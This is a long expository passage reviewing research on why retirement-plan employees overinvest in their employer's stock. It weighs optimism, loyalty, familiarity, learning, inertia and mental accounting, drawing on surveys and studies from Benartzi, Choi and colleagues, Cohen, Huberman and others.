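A 2002 survey by Vanguard, a large manager of retirement funds, found a similar pattern among 501 plan participants, only 33% of whom called their employer's stock riskier than a diversified fund. Working for an unusually stable company does not explain the answers of those who called the stock less risky, since their employers' stocks had an average volatility of 31%, compared with 18% for the market.

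Employees who underestimate their employer's risk can end up with a very large holding even if they expect only a modest return. In the formula, the required extra return is proportional to the firm-specific variance v. At 31% volatility, v is 0.0637, and an employee with g = 2 who puts 25% of their wealth into the stock needs to expect it to beat the market by 3.2 points a year. If the employee believes that volatility is only 20%, v falls to 0.0076 and the same holding requires an expected advantage of just 0.4 points, which almost anyone who likes their company could believe. So researchers who surveyed employees only about expected returns might find their answers fairly sober and miss most of the reason for their overinvestment.

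It is unclear what respondents meant by "risk". Economists mean the spread of possible returns. Employees might mean the chance that the company goes bankrupt, which is small for a large company in any one year. Or they might mean the chance of an unpleasant surprise, which they may think is lower for a company they see every day than for a fund of companies they don't know. The next section discusses this last possibility.

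Researchers have also asked employees to choose between $1,000 to invest as they like and $1,000 of employer stock that they can't sell for some years. Optimism about the company is no reason to choose the stock, because even an employee who is certain it will triple in value could take the cash, buy the same stock, and remain free to sell. An employee who picks the restricted stock must therefore want something other than a high return, perhaps help in resisting the temptation to sell, or must not have noticed that the cash could buy the same stock. The question is therefore useful for distinguishing optimism from other reasons for holding employer stock.

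### After Enron

PLANSPONSOR's *Enron Lessons Fail to Stick* reports on a mid-April 2002 telephone survey of 100 participants who had held employer stock in their 401(k) plan both before and since Enron's bankruptcy four months earlier. On average, they had 30% of their account in employer stock, and a third had more than 50%. Yet 85% were comfortable with their position, and only 25% said Enron had made them less comfortable.

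Half of the employees surveyed rated their company's stock as no riskier than a money market fund. Such funds hold short-term loans to governments and strong companies, and their managers try to keep each share worth exactly one dollar. Individual stocks routinely lose a third of their value in a year. More than half of the employees said they had bought the stock because they believed it was low-risk.

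Some of this confusion is about money market funds. Government bond funds are generally riskier than money market funds, since they can lose money when interest rates rise, yet only a third of the sample rated the stock as no riskier than a government bond fund. So at least a sixth of the sample must have thought the stock was riskier than a government bond fund but no riskier than a money market fund. These people had the order of the two funds backwards, perhaps because they confused "money market" with "stock market", so their answers don't show that they thought their employer's stock was as safe as cash.

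Three quarters of the survey's respondents also said that their employer's stock was no riskier than a technology fund, which may not have been a mistake. By April 2002 technology stocks had been crashing for two years, and many ordinary companies' stocks had been less volatile.

The survey included only people who still held employer stock, so it missed anyone whom Enron had frightened into selling everything. The true share of employees who became less comfortable was therefore probably higher than 25%. With only 100 people surveyed, each percentage could easily be off by 10 points in either direction.

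Employees' answers about how much employer stock is prudent are the most useful for separating overinvestment from optimism. Two thirds of the sample said a safe share was 15% or more, and half said 25% or more. Many of them held roughly what they thought was right, rather than falling short of their own standards through laziness or lack of time, so a reminder to rebalance would have done little for them. The surveys of risk suggest why they considered such large shares safe.

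### Three companies, year by year

Benartzi used filings to compare different companies at one point in time. Choi and colleagues instead followed 94,191 participants at three large companies through most of the 1990s. Hewitt Associates, which ran the three plans, supplied every transaction, so the researchers could see how the stock had performed in the year before each employee's decision. None of the three companies was in finance or technology.

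*Employee Investment Decisions about Company Stock* splits the employer stock's return over the previous year into the return on the S&P 500 and the amount by which the stock beat or trailed it, because employees might respond very differently to a rise in the market and a rise in their own company's stock. It separately examines employees' first contributions after joining the plan, later changes to contributions, and trades of money already in the account. The table shows the effect of a return 10 percentage points higher, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

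| Decision | Employer stock beat the market by 10 points more | The market returned 10 points more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contribution | Desired share of employer stock up 4.5 points | Desired share up 8 points |
| Later change to contributions | Odds of raising the employer stock share up 6% | Odds down 19% |
| Trade of existing savings | No detectable effect on odds of buying employer stock | Odds down 20% |

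The "desired share" comes from a statistical model in which it can be below zero for employees who buy none of the stock, so actual contributions changed less than these figures. But new participants clearly put more into employer stock after it had done well. They took the money mainly from other stock funds, so the total they put into stocks hardly changed, but their savings were less diversified.

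Choi and colleagues summarise their results as showing that employees chase past returns when they direct new contributions and go against them when they trade. The last row of the table suggests that this trading did less to undo the harm from their contributions than the summary implies, because the selling followed rises in the whole market. When the employer's stock had beaten the market, employees were no less likely than usual to buy more of it in a trade. They were more likely to move money into other stock funds, which may have diluted the employer stock a little. But the employees who most needed to sell were those whose company had far outperformed others, and there's no good evidence that its success prompted them to.

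Employees also seem to take some account of risk. New participants put less into employer stock if its price had been volatile during the previous year. In the model, a rise in volatility from 18% to 36% had about the same effect as a return 30 percentage points lower. Employees who had told a surveyor that the stock was safer than the market might well have behaved this way too. They may notice when their stock becomes more volatile than it used to be, yet never compare it with a diversified fund.

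The study is less precise than its 94,191 participants make it look, because they worked for only three companies, and everyone who joined the same company on the same day had seen the same past returns. When the researchers reduced each day's decisions at each company to a single observation, the effect of the employer stock's own performance on first contributions remained significant at two of the three companies. The study also covers one of the best periods in the history of the US stock market, so it provides little evidence about how employees behave in a long decline.

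### Why ten years mattered and one year did not

Benartzi found that the previous year's return made no significant difference, while Choi and colleagues found that it strongly influenced new participants. The results differ because employees rarely revisit their decisions, so contributions in any given year mostly reflect choices made in earlier years. Three years after joining, 42% of participants at the three companies had neither changed their contributions nor made a trade.

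Suppose a different tenth of a company's employees set their contributions in each of the past ten years, looking only at the previous year's return and never changing their choice afterward. Last year's return then affects only a tenth of current contributions, too little to see in plan totals. The ten-year return combines the returns from all ten years, so it appears to have a strong effect on contributions even though no employee looked back more than one year.

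Evidence from the three companies suggests that employees glance at how the stock has been doing when they join, choose an allocation and then leave it alone, rather than study a decade of strong returns and conclude that they will continue. The contributions of 39.70% in Benartzi's data might then reflect enthusiasm that many employees felt years earlier and had since lost. Employees do extrapolate when they make the choice, but the large holding that follows owes a good deal to inertia, so we shouldn't assume that employees in 1993 still held the beliefs that their contributions imply.

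### Inferring beliefs from newer plans

All this evidence dates from 2002 or earlier. Egan, MacKay and Yang (2021), in *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios?*, analysed about 70,000 401(k) plans from 2009 to 2019. They had no survey answers, so they inferred employees' beliefs from their holdings.

Their method uses the same logic as the formula a = g·w·v, applied to the whole menu of funds. A sensible investor keeps adding to a fund until its expected return, after fees and above the safe rate, just pays for the extra risk. For a fund with expected return μ and fee p, and with a safe rate r, this means

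μ − p − r = λ × (the risk that another dollar in the fund adds)

where λ is risk aversion, the same quantity as g. The holdings and the funds' past volatility give the risk term, and the fee is public. That leaves both μ and λ unknown. To separate them, the researchers looked at how holdings respond to fees. A higher fee lowers the return in the same way as a worse forecast would, so employees who move a lot of money in response to a small fee must not mind risk very much. Once λ is known, the equation gives μ. Because a fund company might charge more for funds that savers already love, they relied on differences in fees that reflect how expensive the company is in general.

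The estimates imply that employees at different companies expected very different returns from the same investment. In 2019, participants at the electric truck maker Rivian invested as if they expected Vanguard's fund of large US companies to return 8.09%, while participants at the sweet maker Jelly Belly invested as if they expected 4.45%. Egan and colleagues report that, across all the plans, differences in beliefs explained twice as much of the variation in portfolios as differences in risk aversion.

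Beliefs differed partly because employees of listed companies became more optimistic about the whole stock market after their own company had done well. Egan and colleagues estimate that a stock return 10 points higher raised the expected market return by about 0.01 points, so even a stock that doubled would add only about 0.1. The company's growth seems to matter more than its share price. When a company increased its investment by 10%, its employees expected about 0.18 points more from the market than employees of other companies in the same industry. That effect shrinks to about 0.04 points when each plan is compared with itself over time, and the effects of sales growth and hiring are no longer statistically significant. Some of the pattern may therefore come from lasting differences between growing and stagnant companies, such as the kind of people they hire.

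These are beliefs about the market, and the study doesn't estimate how employees' views of their employer's own stock change with its performance. If people treat their company's good year as news about the whole economy, they probably treat it as even bigger news about the company. This inference would agree with Benartzi. Employer stock also made up only 3.0% of the average plan's assets in these years, and the median plan held none.

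A more basic limitation for our question is that the method counts whatever risk and fees can't explain as belief. An employee who keeps a fund out of habit looks the same in the model as one who expects it to do well. Egan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only plans in their first year, when nobody could yet be keeping an old choice out of habit, and got similar results. They also found that the inferred expectations for individual funds rose and fell with those of professional analysts, although the correlation was only 0.26. These checks are fairly convincing for ordinary funds, but would be less so for employer stock, which people may hold out of loyalty or because it came with the job.

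When the researchers extended the model to include the risk to employees' wages, they found that employees invested as if they ignored that risk. Participants in riskier industries were, if anything, more optimistic about the stock market than others, even though their jobs were more likely to suffer in the same downturn that hurt their savings.

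## Single-business firms and conglomerates: is it loyalty, familiarity or learning?

An employee of a company that makes only trucks can put retirement savings into a truck business by buying its stock. Someone who does the same job in the truck division of a conglomerate, which owns several unrelated businesses, is offered stock in the whole group through the 401(k) plan, so most of the money might go into insurance and kitchen appliances. Cohen (2009), in *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice*, used this difference to test whether employees buy their employer's stock out of loyalty, an attachment that makes the stock attractive apart from any expected profit.

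If employees are loyal mainly to the business they work in, a conglomerate's stock should appeal to its employees less than a single-business firm's stock appeals to its own, because only part of each dollar invested in a conglomerate supports the employee's business. As this predicts, Cohen found that employees of single-business firms invested 10 percentage points, or 75%, more in company stock than conglomerate employees did. These figures imply allocations of about 23% and 13%.

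Familiarity bias could produce the same gap, since the truck worker may consider trucks a safer or more profitable investment just because he knows them. Learning could also produce it, if the worker knows things about the truck business that make its stock less risky to own. The explanation matters because a loyal employee may judge the company accurately and overinvest anyway, while an employee with familiarity bias is too optimistic about it. If learning explains the whole holding, the employee is neither overinvested nor too optimistic.

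### What the gap can and can't show

Cohen's test depends on employees caring more about their division than about the conglomerate, which isn't always true. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a study that found people identify most with whichever unit gives them more status, and otherwise tend to identify with the larger organization. Someone in an obscure division of a famous conglomerate may be prouder of the conglomerate. This might help explain why General Electric's plan held so much GE stock, even though the company's businesses ranged from jet engines to television.

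The two kinds of company may also attract different people. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2005), in *Inside Information and the Own Company Stock Puzzle*, report Cohen's finding that employees who move from single-business firms to conglomerates reduce their holdings of company stock. This makes it less likely that differences between the people each company hires explain the entire gap. But the move also makes the employer's stock less familiar, and makes an employee's knowledge of one business less useful for judging it, so the finding doesn't separate loyalty from familiarity or learning.

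Portland General's employees are a partial counterexample. They kept their Enron stock despite feeling little loyalty to Enron, but not all of them were free to sell it.

Optimism about one's own division can also create a gap, depending on how employees think about risk. Suppose a conglomerate has four equal divisions and an employee expects only their own to beat the market, by a points a year. They should then expect the whole group to beat it by a/4. Under the earlier formula w = a/(g·v), an employee who ignores the group's lower risk will hold a quarter as much stock as in a single-business firm. But if the divisions' firm-specific risks are unrelated, combining four of them also cuts v to a quarter, and an employee who takes this into account will hold as much as in a single-business firm. In Cohen's data, conglomerate employees held about 57% as much as employees of single-business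 firms. This lies between the two predictions, so optimism could explain the gap without any loyalty.

Cohen estimates that loyalty costs employees nearly 20% of their retirement income. The certainty-equivalent formula gives a similar loss, 19%, for someone who keeps 23% of their wealth in the stock for forty years (again with g = 2 and v = 0.0972). But conglomerate employees also hold some company stock, and the extra loss from holding 23% instead of 13% is only about 13%. Most contributions also stay invested for far less than forty years. Cohen's estimate therefore looks high for the cost of loyalty alone, although that cost would be higher with riskier stocks or more cautious employees.

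### Telephone customers and familiarity

Huberman (2001), in *Familiarity Breeds Investment*, studied people who bought stock in a company they knew as customers. In 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone service, which passed to seven regional companies. All seven traded on the New York Stock Exchange, so a customer in Georgia could buy shares in the Californian company as easily as in the local one. Yet in late 1996 the local company had more shareholder accounts than any of the other six in all of the 48 places studied (47 states and Washington, D.C.) except Montana. About two in seven accounts were with the local company, compared with the one in seven expected if location made no difference.

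These holdings were substantial. The average account in a local company was worth $13,817, compared with $8,869 for accounts in the others, excluding BellSouth because it counted its accounts differently. For comparison, the median American family had a net worth of $56,400 in 1995. Shareholdings by the telephone companies' employees don't explain the pattern, because each company's retirement plan held its shares through a trustee and appeared as a single account.

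If anything, the customers should have avoided their local company, because a regional slump could hurt both its profits and their own jobs. Employees who own their employer's stock take a more severe version of this risk. Past sales campaigns may explain some of the local holdings. *Marketing Shareholder Democracy in the Regions* covers how the Bell companies promoted their securities to the public long before the breakup. But AT&T's shareholders received stock in all seven regional companies in 1984, so people who bought shares in those early campaigns would have ended up with equal stakes in each company, not extra stock in the local one.

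Huberman's data are better evidence for familiarity than Cohen's, because few people feel loyal to their telephone company. Rice Business' *Investors Buy What They Know* describes a similar effect of advertising. In a sample of 5,776 firms, a 10% increase in advertising spending was associated with 2.7% more independent shareholders but only 0.5% more institutional ones.

None of this shows directly that familiar stocks make people optimistic. For that, Huberman relies on an experiment in which Kilka and Weber asked German and American business students to forecast stock returns. Each group expected higher and less variable returns from its own country's stocks. Huberman also cites a 1995 John Hancock and Gallup survey in which 803 retirement savers rated their employer's stock as their most familiar investment and as safer than a diversified stock fund.

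Huberman rejects the idea that local investors were using better information. Informed investors should find as many reasons to sell a stock as to buy it, and they should trade often. But the local company had at least as many accounts as the average outside one in every state, and people who buy familiar stocks mostly keep them. The argument about trading frequency is convincing, but the first argument overlooks that information can increase a holding even when good and bad news are equally common.

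### How learning could justify a holding

In Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp's model, an employee has limited time and attention to spend on learning about either a bonus or the stock market. The employee then decides how hard to work and what to invest in. The bonus and the company's stock depend partly on the same thing, which the model calls γ:

bonus = average bonus + β·γ + ε

stock payoff = average payoff + γ

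Here γ is the company's performance, β is how strongly the bonus depends on it, and ε is everything else that affects the bonus. Learning about the bonus helps the employee decide whether extra effort is worthwhile. The employee also learns something about γ, and therefore about the stock.

On average, the employee's holding of company stock is

premium/(ρ × remaining variance) − hedge

The premium is the stock's expected payoff minus what the same money would earn in a safe investment. The remaining variance is the uncertainty left after learning, and ρ measures risk aversion. The hedge reduces the holding because the employee's pay already depends on γ. Without learning, the formula reduces to the standard advice to hold less of your employer's stock than other people do. Learning reduces the remaining variance, so the first term grows. Good and bad news may be equally common, but both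 reduce the employee's uncertainty, and a less uncertain investor can sensibly hold more of any stock with a positive premium.

In Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp's numerical example, learning about the bonus lowers the stock's volatility from 30% to about 21% from the employee's point of view. The employee then puts 57% of the portfolio into company stock, compared with 28% without learning.

The model explains Cohen's gap by assuming that a conglomerate employee's bonus depends less on the group's stock. When β falls from 0.8 to 0.4, learning about the bonus reveals too little about the stock to be worth the effort. The employee learns about the market instead and holds only as much company stock as someone who can't learn at all.

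The model works mathematically, but the example assumes a very generous premium of 18 cents a share for the company, compared with 8 cents for the market. The company's risk is unrelated to the market's, so it should earn no premium. If the premium is zero, the first term disappears however much the employee learns, leaving only the hedge, and the employee should on average bet against the company. Learning can therefore improve the employer's stock as an investment if it is already a good one, but it can't explain why it was good to begin with.

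The model also can't easily explain why employees call their employer's stock safer than a diversified fund. Even after learning, the employee in the example faces 21% volatility from the company and 20% from the market. In the model, an employee would also sell after bad enough news, but many real employees never change their investments.

Employees sometimes know useful things about their employer. Karimi (2025), in *Inside the Firm*, found that ordinary employees' stock purchases at takeover targets help predict the gains from a merger. But such knowledge should lead employees to vary their purchases over time, not to keep a large holding for years.

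### Asking employees about their attitudes

Cohen inferred loyalty from the kind of company people worked for. Benartzi's survey asked about loyalty directly and found no significant effect on holdings. In *Lack of diversification among employee stock owners*, Pendleton and Robinson (2018) tested several explanations at once on 943 British employees at 53 companies.

All of them had acquired stock through Save As You Earn, a savings plan with options to buy the employer's shares after three or five years, usually at a 20% discount. When the options matured, employees could take their savings in cash, buy the shares and sell them at once, or buy and keep them. Nobody was required to keep the shares, so those who did kept them through either choice or inertia. Of those who had kept some, 22% had at least half of their savings and investments in them, not counting their home or company pension.

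Pendleton and Robinson measured familiarity by agreement with the statement "I feel I know this company really well." They measured commitment with questions on matters such as pride in the company and feeling part of it, and inertia by how rarely people reviewed their finances. They then estimated how each answer changed the chance that someone had at least 75% of their savings in the stock, as 10% of the sample did.

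Each extra point of familiarity on a five-point scale raised the chance that an employee held a lot of the employer's stock by 1.6 percentage points, while commitment had no effect. Employees who never reviewed their finances were 6.2 points more likely to hold a lot of it than those who reviewed them every quarter. Believing the stock to be safer than a diversified fund raised the chance by 2.4 points. Employees who expected last year's price rise to continue were no more likely to hold a lot of the stock.

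This is weaker evidence for familiarity over loyalty than it seems. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated effect of familiarity was 0.18 and that of commitment was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.22 either way. Commitment could therefore matter as much as familiarity without the study detecting it. The sample also left out everyone who had sold all their shares. If loyalty mainly determines whether people keep any stock, comparing only those who did would miss most of its effect. Only about 3% of the plan members invited to take the survey did so.

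Pendleton and Robinson also found an effect of what they call reciprocity, a feeling of owing the company something for providing the stock plan. Each extra point on their reciprocity measure raised the chance of a very concentrated holding by 1.8 percentage points. They treat reciprocity as different from commitment, but keeping shares out of gratitude rather than for profit is loyalty in the sense used here. One of their four questions on reciprocity was whether the plan made people "feel part of a family at work." Their results therefore count against pride in the company as a motive, but not against every kind of attachment.

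The effect might also run the other way, because employees with a lot of stock have more to be grateful for. There is experimental evidence that owning stock changes how people behave towards a company. Columbia Business School's *Owning Company's Stock Drives Brand Loyalty and Increases Spending* describes a programme that gave customers $5 or $10 of stock in companies such as Taco Bell and McDonald's. The customers doubled their weekly spending at the company whose stock they received.

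### Can affection alone make people buy a stock?

In *Do Investors Buy What They Know?*, Keloharju, Knüpfer and Linnainmaa (2012) illustrate their theory that customers buy a company's stock partly as fans by mentioning the Green Bay Packers, an American football team with more than 100,000 shareholders. The team's shares have never paid a dividend and can't rise in value, and owners can sell them only back to the team for a fraction of what they paid, so nobody could buy them out of optimism about the return.

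They tested the theory with records of Finnish investors' trades. An investor who used a particular stockbroker had an 18.2% chance of owning shares in that broker's company, compared with 4.6% for other investors. Owners of a make of car were 51 to 83% more likely than owners of other makes to hold shares in the related company. The broker result could arise because brokers might recommend their own company's stock, but car dealers have little reason to recommend the carmaker's.

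People might also choose a broker because they already like the company. Keloharju and colleagues therefore looked at two mergers between brokers and insurance companies, which turned the brokers' customers into the insurers' customers through no choice of their own. These people became more likely to buy the insurers' stock, so being a customer seems to cause some of the buying. Inheriting bank shares or receiving them as a gift also made people more likely to become the bank's customers, but this effect was weaker.

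The customers didn't seem to know more than other investors. They earned no better returns on the stock and behaved no differently around earnings announcements. They also seemed to value the stock much as others did, judging by the prices at which they offered to trade. An earlier draft by Keloharju and colleagues also reports that customers avoided buying stock in their broker's direct rivals. That looks like loyalty, and *Disloyalty aversion* describes a similar reluctance to bet against people one is close to.

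This is the best evidence that affection can lead people to buy a stock they aren't especially optimistic about. But the median investor in the Finnish data had a portfolio of only about €4,000. People may be willing to spend a few hundred euros on stock in a company they like without being willing to risk most of their retirement savings for the same reason.

### Which observations separate the explanations

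The table compares the evidence with what each explanation predicts if it operates alone.

| Observation | Loyalty | Familiarity | Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees of single-business firms hold more company stock | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Employees who move to a conglomerate reduce their holdings | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Many employees call the stock safer than a diversified fund | Not predicted | Fits | Fits only if they learn a great deal |
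| Many employees rarely trade | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Commitment has no detectable effect on how concentrated holdings are | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Customers buy more of a stock but value it much as others do | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

Cohen's main comparison is consistent with loyalty, familiarity and learning, so the case for loyalty needs other evidence. Learning is the weakest explanation of the three, because it requires employees to act on news and the stock to pay a premium that diversified investors have no reason to offer. It might still explain why some employees hold a little more of their employer's stock.

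Loyalty and familiarity are harder to separate, since people usually know the companies they are attached to. The Finnish customers' behaviour favours loyalty, but the surveys of employees favour familiarity, and the surveys are more relevant to large holdings in retirement accounts. If familiarity is the main cause, many of these employees are too optimistic about their employer as well as overinvested in it.

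Researchers could distinguish familiarity bias from loyalty more directly by asking conglomerate employees to forecast the profits of their own division and the others. Employees with familiarity bias should be too optimistic about their own division, whereas loyal employees needn't be, even if they would like to buy much more stock in it.

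## Companies that let employees sell: the evidence for inertia

Loyalty, familiarity and learning all give employees a reason to want their employer's stock. Inertia, or leaving an investment where it was put even when changing it is free, doesn't depend on their view of the company. In *Are Empowerment and Education Enough?*, Choi and colleagues looked for inertia at five large companies, which they call A to E. Each company matched employees' contributions in its own stock and restricted sales of that stock, but let employees sell once they reached a certain age or length of service, or changed the rules for everyone.

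### What employees did when they could sell

The table shows how much of the match account employees still held in employer stock.

| Company | What employees could sell | What they still held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | From 2002, 25% at age 45, 50% at 50 and everything at 55 | About 93% at ages 45 to 50, 76% at 56, and never below 64% up to age 65 |
| B | With ten years' service, 25% at age 50, 50% at 55 and 75% at 60 | Usually over 90% at ages 50 to 65 |
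| C | Half after ten years in the plan (five years from age 55), and everything from age 60 | Over 90% for most employees, years after they could sell |
| D | Everything from February 2002 | 84% at the end of 2003 |
| E | Everything from mid-2002 | 90% for the average employee under 50 and over 80% for older ones, at the end of 2003 |

Company D is the clearest case, because complicated age rules can't have confused anyone after February 2002. Almost two years later, 84% of match balances were still in company stock. The company kept making new matching contributions in stock, so an employee who wanted no company stock had to keep selling. But the percentage in stock fell slowly. If many employees had sold once and then forgotten about it, the percentage would have dropped sharply in 2002 and then gradually risen.

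Nellie Liang, who commented on the paper, pointed out a sensible reason to keep employer stock. Under certain conditions, employees pay the lower capital gains rate on the growth of employer stock in a 401(k) plan, but the full income tax rate on the growth of other investments. This matters most to well-paid employees whose stock has risen a lot. Yet at companies A and E, employees with larger balances sold more of their stock than others did, so tax probably isn't the main reason employees kept it.

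Another discussant, Francesco Giavazzi, described a similar case in Italy. Employers there had to put 8 to 10% of take-home pay into accounts that were in effect loans to the company at below-market interest. When the government let employees invest the contributions elsewhere, hardly any did. Giavazzi noted that some employees may have valued the safety of these accounts, which ranked ahead of the company's other debts in bankruptcy.

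Company D's employees showed little enthusiasm for the stock when they invested their own money. At the end of 2003, employer stock made up 28% of the plan's assets, and the match account made up 25%. If 84% of the match account was in the stock, that accounted for 21 of the 28 percentage points. The other 7 points came from employees' own contributions, which made up three quarters of the plan, so only about 9% of those contributions were in the stock.

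This is hard to reconcile with strong optimism about the company. However, employees might have wanted about 28% of their savings in the stock and kept their own money out of it because the match already supplied most of that 28%.

### The flypaper experiment

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2007), in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, tested whether employees coordinate the two accounts in this way. Until March 2003, a large retailer paid its match in its own stock. Employees who joined the plan from March onwards had to choose investments for both their own contributions and the match. The change did not affect what employees could own, because they could already sell the matched stock at any time.

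| Share of 2003 contributions going into employer stock | Joined in February | Joined in March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own contributions | 23.2% | 19.9% |
| Match | 94.7% | 26.8% |
| Both together | 55.9% | 22.5% |

The employees who joined in February and those who joined in March had similar characteristics, so they probably wanted similar amounts of the stock. If they wanted 22.5%, the match alone gave the February group more than they wanted. Yet the February group put slightly more of their own money into the stock than the March group did.

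Choi and colleagues call this a flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it lands. Inertia can explain why employees didn't sell the stock later, but not what they chose on joining, when they were filling in the form anyway. The researchers attribute that choice to mental accounting, which means making decisions about one account without considering the others. February's joiners seem to have thought only about their own contributions and put about 23% of them into the stock, while March's joiners, who had to think about both accounts, put in about 23% of the total.

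Part of the gap could arise because employees can't put less than 0% of their own contributions into the stock, so a February joiner who wanted very little of it would still have received a lot from the match. Choi and colleagues estimate that, without this limit, February's joiners would have put 35% of total contributions into the stock, well below the actual 56% but still above the 23% that March's joiners chose. The limit should also have led more people to choose exactly zero in February than in March, but about half of each group did.

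Some employees may not have known that the match was in stock. For this to explain the whole effect, at least 92% of employees would have had to be unaware of it, which seems too many for a heavily advertised benefit. But whether employees didn't know about the stock or, because of mental accounting, never thought about it, they weren't expressing an opinion of the company by keeping it.

Match balances show little about how much employer stock employees wanted, because those who wanted none and those who wanted a lot kept nearly the same share of their match in it. About half of those who joined just before the change put none of their own money into the stock. At the end of 2003, February's joiners still had an average of 94% of their match balances in it. Even if the half who put in none of their own money did all the selling, they would still have kept about 89% of their match in the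 stock.

An earlier draft of *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice* describes a second change at the same retailer. In April 2005, the company began investing new match money in the same way as employees' own contributions for anyone who had never chosen an investment for their match. This affected 91% of those who had joined before March 2003. Across everyone who had joined by then, the share of new match money going into employer stock immediately fell from 94% to 38%. Almost nobody reversed the change, and employees didn't buy more of the stock with their own contributions to make up for it. Since the same people accepted both allocations, the 94% can't have reflected a firm opinion of the company.

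However, employees mostly kept the employer stock they already had. Over the year, its share of match balances fell only from 93% to 81%. Because of results like these, Choi and colleagues expected little effect from the right to sell that Congress created in 2006.

### The length of the menu

Employees do choose how to invest their own contributions, but the design of the plan influences this choice too. Liang and Weisbenner found that employees put 59% of their own contributions into employer stock when it was one of only two options, 26% when it was one of four, 18% when it was one of six, and 13% when there were ten or more. These figures are close to what employees would get by dividing their money equally among all the options, a strategy known as the 1/n rule. (The 59% is shaky, as it comes from only 17 observations.)

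Companies with short menus might happen to employ people who like the stock, so Liang and Weisbenner also followed companies that added options. If employees split their money equally among the options, going from five to ten would cut the stock's share from 20% to 10%. Their estimates imply that the actual share would fall by about 2 percentage points in the first year, 6 after three years and 9 after five, although few companies were in the sample long enough for the five-year estimate to be precise. The delay could mean that employees adjusted slowly, or that new employees who chose from the longer menu gradually replaced the old ones. Liang and Weisbenner doubted the second explanation because it would require about a fifth of the workforce to leave each year. That rate is plausible for some employers, so turnover may explain some of the delay.

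Few people spread their money over the whole menu. *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006) examined the records of more than half a million participants and found that they typically used three or four funds, whether the plan offered 4 or 59. Fewer than 0.5% had money in every fund. The main analysis left out employer stock, so it doesn't directly contradict Liang and Weisbenner, and both results can easily hold at once. If people pick three options at random from n and split their money equally, a given option has a 3/n chance of being picked and then receives a third of the money, so its average share is 1/n even though nobody follows the 1/n rule.

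Employees don't choose at random, and the number of options in a plan explains only about a tenth of the variation in how much employer stock they buy. Beliefs about the company could explain much of the rest. But employees can buy twice as much of the same company's stock when their plan offers four options instead of ten, so even the average employee's own contributions are an imperfect measure of optimism.

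### Two years of bad news

Employees who hold their employer's stock only because they never think about it might sell if something drew their attention to it. Enron's collapse was an obvious prompt, and *The New York Times* alone ran 1,364 stories mentioning the company in six months. Choi and colleagues counted stories about Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing, a telecommunications company that went bankrupt in January 2002. Between October 2001 and the end of 2003, five major newspapers ran 12,047 of these stories and three television networks ran 1,927.

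They assumed that each story's influence fades at a steady rate. If N is the number of stories on a given day, the impact of the news on day t is

(1 − δ) × (N on day t + δ × N one day earlier + δ² × N two days earlier + …)

A higher δ means people remember a story for longer. Its influence halves in about a week at δ = 0.9 and in half a day at δ = 0.25. The researchers then tested whether employees at a large group of companies moved more money out of employer stock on days when the impact was higher, after allowing for market returns and long-term trends. Adding up the estimated daily effects gives the total fall caused by the news.

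Before the scandal, these employees had 36% of their 401(k) money in employer stock. The news lowered that share by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on which stories the researchers counted and how fast they assumed people forget. The share fell much further overall, to 26% by April 2003, but the stock market was also falling, which shrinks the share even if nobody sells.

Some of the companies may not have offered employer stock or may have barred employees from selling it, which would dilute the average effect. In a survey of about 450 large firms, 49% offered employer stock, and 78% of those had no restrictions on selling matched stock. Dividing the largest estimate, 2.35 points, by 0.49 and then by 0.78 gives 6.15 points, which Choi and colleagues treat as an upper bound for firms without restrictions.

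This bound is probably too high. If only 49% of the companies offered their own stock, their plans would need to hold an average of about 73% of their assets in it to produce 36% overall. The paper cites an estimate that such plans held 50% in 1998. At 50%, about 72% of the companies must have offered the stock, and the bound falls to roughly 4 points.

A more serious problem, raised by both Liang and the economist William Brainard, is that the method measures sales within days of the news. Only about one in six accounts had any transfer during 2002. An employee who worried about Enron in January and sold in June would hardly affect the estimate. Employees might also have responded by directing new contributions elsewhere, which the main estimate does not count.

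Choi and colleagues examined new contributions at two companies. At company D, the share going into employer stock dipped slightly after the scandal and then kept rising. At company F, it rose slowly throughout 2002 and 2003, though the records begin only after Enron's bankruptcy. These results make it less likely that the main estimate missed a large but slow response.

Liang also questioned whether employees should have responded at all. Enron was an extreme case of fraud, and employees elsewhere may have reasonably concluded that they had learned nothing new about their own company from it. If they had bought more of their employer's stock after reading about the success of Amazon or eBay, economists would have called that a mistake. This is a good reason for employees not to change their opinion of the company, but it doesn't justify having had 36% in the stock to begin with.

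The comparison with Texas avoids the problem of slow reactions because it uses people who had just joined their plan. Enron had its headquarters in Houston, where the local newspaper ran 1,122 stories mentioning the company in six months and many residents knew someone who had lost a job. Choi and colleagues compared new participants at two large retailers, C and G. Those in Texas didn't cut back on employer stock any more than those elsewhere, and at company G neither did those in Houston. Living near Enron seems to have had no additional effect, though national coverage was so heavy that it may have affected everyone equally, an effect this comparison couldn't measure.

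### What inertia cannot explain

Employees often leave even the instructions for their new contributions unchanged, as at the three companies described earlier. Among the retailer's employees who joined the plan in late 1998 and were still there five years later, 72% were putting the same share of their own contributions into employer stock as when they joined. The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who were making a decision at the time.

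Inertia can't explain what the retailer's March 2003 joiners chose, because they had to make a choice and the company no longer put the match into stock for them. They also chose more than a year after Enron failed. About half chose no employer stock. Since the average share in employer stock was 22.5%, the other half must have averaged about 45%. Under the formula and assumptions used earlier, someone whose only wealth was this account would need to expect the stock to beat the market by almost 9 percentage points a year to justify a 45% share. A new account is small, though, so some of these people may have chosen carelessly or had other savings.

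Company F had 46% of its plan assets in employer stock at the end of 2003, although it never put the match there by default and instead invested it in whatever employees had chosen for their own contributions. Company G had 77% of its plan assets in employer stock at the end of 2002, but the match account was only 21% of the plan. Even if the whole match account was in employer stock, employees must have had about 71% of their own savings in the stock. Rising share prices may have inflated both figures, but the original purchases were voluntary.

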